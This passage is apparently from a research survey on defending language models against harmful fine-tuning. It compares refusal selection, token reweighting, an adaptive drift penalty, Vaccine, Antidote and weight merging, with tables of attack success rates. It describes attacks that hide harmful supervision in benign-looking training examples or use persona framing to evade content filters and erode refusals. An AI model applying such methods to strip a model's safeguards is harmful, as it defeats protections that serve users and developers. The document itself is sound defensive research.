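Format matching also helped with those poor examples, lowering Llama3-8B's rate with BeaverTails from 59.23% to 20.46% without selecting examples by content. The change of layout may not explain the whole drop, because LLaMA-2 13B rewrote the examples and could have replaced some unsafe answers with refusals.

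Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods only on ordinary task datasets, so these results do not show which would work better on altered data. Eiras and colleagues tested altered data, but they did not test choosing refusals based on the model's own answers. For persona framing, the format of the refusals is likely to matter more than which ones are chosen. Unmodified refusals often failed when the customer's data had a persona, and DataRx leaves its refusals in their original format. Choosing better refusals might be enough for recast data, whose format is closer to that of the refusals.

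A provider could also use DataRx to choose the refusals and then rewrite them in the customer's format. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they combined DataRx with refusals generated by another method. On Llama3-8B, choosing among those refusals by score lowered the average rate from 11.99% to 3.40%, so selecting by score can add to the benefit of other improvements in the data.

### Giving less weight to suspicious tokens

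A provider can reduce what the model learns from dangerous parts of an answer instead of adding refusals. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with two reference models, the original safety-trained model and a copy they had made unsafe by training it on toxic data. The two usually give similar probabilities to harmless text, but the unsafe copy gives much higher probabilities to harmful text.

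The method compares the two models at every token of every training answer. Suppose the safe model gives the token probability $p$ and the unsafe one gives it $q$. With the settings in the experiments, the full training objective works out to roughly the same as ordinary fine-tuning with each token's contribution multiplied by

$$w = \min\left(1,\; \frac{2p}{p+q}\right)$$

If the safe model gives the token at least as high a probability as the unsafe model does, $w$ is 1 and the token has its normal effect on training. If $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.19, $w$ is 0.1 and the token has a tenth of its normal effect.

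An and colleagues tested the method on openly harmful examples, on ordinary conversation summaries from SAMSum, and on a harder case in which an attacker hides harmful content within ordinary examples to avoid content filters. The table gives attack success rates after full fine-tuning.

| Training data | LLaMA-2 7B, standard | LLaMA-2 7B, weighted | Gemma-3-4B, standard | Gemma-3-4B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, standard | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
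|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 87.8% | 2.1% | 91.5% | 3.9% | 95.1% | 1.8% |
| Harm concealed in GSM8K | 42.2% | 1.3% | 91.5% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 33.3% |
| Harm concealed in SAMSum | 77.2% | 48.7% | 90.0% | 75.4% | 83.3% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary SAMSum | 22.1% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.6% | 20.5% | 14.2% |

The weighting worked very well on openly harmful data but left most models unsafe when the harm was concealed. On ordinary SAMSum, it lowered summarisation performance by 1.2 to 3.2 points.

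They did not test it on altered task data with no harmful content. The two reference models would probably agree about most of an answer to a household question, so the weighting might barely reduce the effect of recast PIQA data. The promises of obedience in persona framing could produce more disagreement. The SAMSum result is somewhat encouraging, because the weighting improved safety even though no example was harmful. The two models must have disagreed about some of those tokens, but the result does not show which ones.

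The provider also has to make the unsafe model, keep it secure and run it on every customer's data. An and colleagues describe this extra work as small compared with full fine-tuning. They warn that the method may miss kinds of harm missing from the unsafe model's training data.

### Holding the model closer to its original behaviour

Another approach is to penalise training for changing the model's predictions. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P_0(v)$ and the model under training gives it $P_\theta(v)$, the usual penalty at each position is

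$$D = \sum_v P_0(v)\,\log\frac{P_0(v)}{P_\theta(v)}$$

which is zero when the predictions are the same. A weak penalty gives little protection, but a strong one prevents the model from learning the task. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, therefore changed its strength during training according to how dangerous each batch of examples appeared. If $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $s$ is a danger score between 0 and 1, the total loss is

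$$(1-\beta)\,\ell + \beta D, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

They tried two ways of finding $s$. One trains a simple classifier on the original model's internal state just before it starts to answer. The other needs more compute and uses a judge model to score the model's answers.

They first trained five small models on 300 openly harmful examples for 20 epochs. The table shows the range of attack success rates across the five models, and results for several earlier defences.

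| Defence | When it acts | Range of ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.27–97.27% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 86.29–89.34% |
| Lisa | During fine-tuning | 63.17–68.98% |
| First tokens protected | During fine-tuning | 4.33–14.00% |
| Adaptive penalty | During fine-tuning | 1.67–9.06% |
| Antidote | After fine-tuning | 58.59–63.82% |

Lisa is a method related to safety mixing. It alternates between training on the customer's data and training on safety data, and limits how far the weights can move in each stage. The defence that protects the first tokens is the method by Qi, Panda and colleagues described earlier.

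Adapting the penalty made little difference in this test. Goel and colleagues also tried fixed penalties, and with $\beta$ held at 0.9 they measured rates of 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 6.67% and 9.06% for the adaptive penalty. This is unsurprising because every example was harmful, so the adaptive penalty should have stayed near its maximum. Varying the strength should matter more on mixed or harmless data, where it lets the model learn the task.

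That same feature could be a weakness against altered task data. A question about household physics should get a low danger score whether or not someone has recast it, so the penalty would be near its minimum. Goel and colleagues did not test such data, but they tested two related kinds.

The first was a set of 100 persona examples with no task data. Standard training on these gave attack success rates between 4.33% and 22.83%, and the adaptive penalty lowered them to between 0.83% and 16.00%. The penalty helped Llama-3.1-8B most, lowering its rate from 19.67% to 0.83%, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 16.00% of requests. On Llama-3.2-3B, protecting the first tokens worked better than the penalty.

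The second was ordinary GSM8K data. The adaptive penalty lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate from 12.33% to 2.67%, but Qwen2.5-3B's only from 14.00% to 13.33%. It also gave all five models better accuracy on GSM8K than standard training did. However, standard training had made four of the five worse at these problems than before, so staying close to the original model helped. The penalty might instead reduce accuracy on tasks that require a larger change to the model.

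Training with the internal classifier took no longer than usual but needed about twice the memory. The judge model increased training time by 17.5%. Storing the original model's predictions in advance reduced the extra GPU memory needed, but the storage required grows with the dataset. Goel and colleagues estimate that 300 long examples could need about 74 GB, so this method may be impractical for a large task dataset.

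### Preparing the model beforehand and repairing it afterwards

Before releasing a model, a developer can also try to make its refusals harder to remove. Vaccine (Huang and colleagues, 2024) disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. This protection is in the published weights, whereas safety mixing depends on whoever runs the fine-tuning.

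In the comparison by Goel and colleagues, Vaccine lowered attack success rates only from about 97% to between 86% and 89%. The test was severe, with twenty passes over purely harmful data, and Goel and colleagues had a competing method to promote. Because the data was all openly harmful, the comparison gives no evidence about harmless examples in an altered format. They estimated that Vaccine takes two to three times the resources of normal training, with some loss of performance on harmless tasks. The developer needs these extra resources once for each model instead of once for each customer.

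Antidote, also by Huang and colleagues (2025), works on the finished model. It uses a set of harmful requests and answers to estimate which weights contribute most to harmful behaviour, then removes them. It does not need the customer's training data, so a company could apply it to a downloaded model of unknown origin. But in the same test it left attack success rates near 60%, and removing more weights can damage other abilities. The comparison again used openly harmful data and no altered task datasets.

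Merging is a simpler repair. It averages the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$$

The second form shows that merging keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of the change that fine-tuning made. The calculation takes little compute, so a developer could try several values of $\lambda$ and measure accuracy and refusal at each. A value near 1 would restore little safety, and a low value would discard much of what the model had learned about the task.

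Goel and colleagues describe merging but report no results for it. Merging might suit altered task data because it does not depend on recognising harm in the examples. In the experiments on weight drift, one model lost most of its safety late in training, after most of the change in its weights had already happened, so undoing part of that change might restore refusal without destroying the new skill. A trial on recast PIQA data could test this by plotting task accuracy and attack success rate against $\lambda$.
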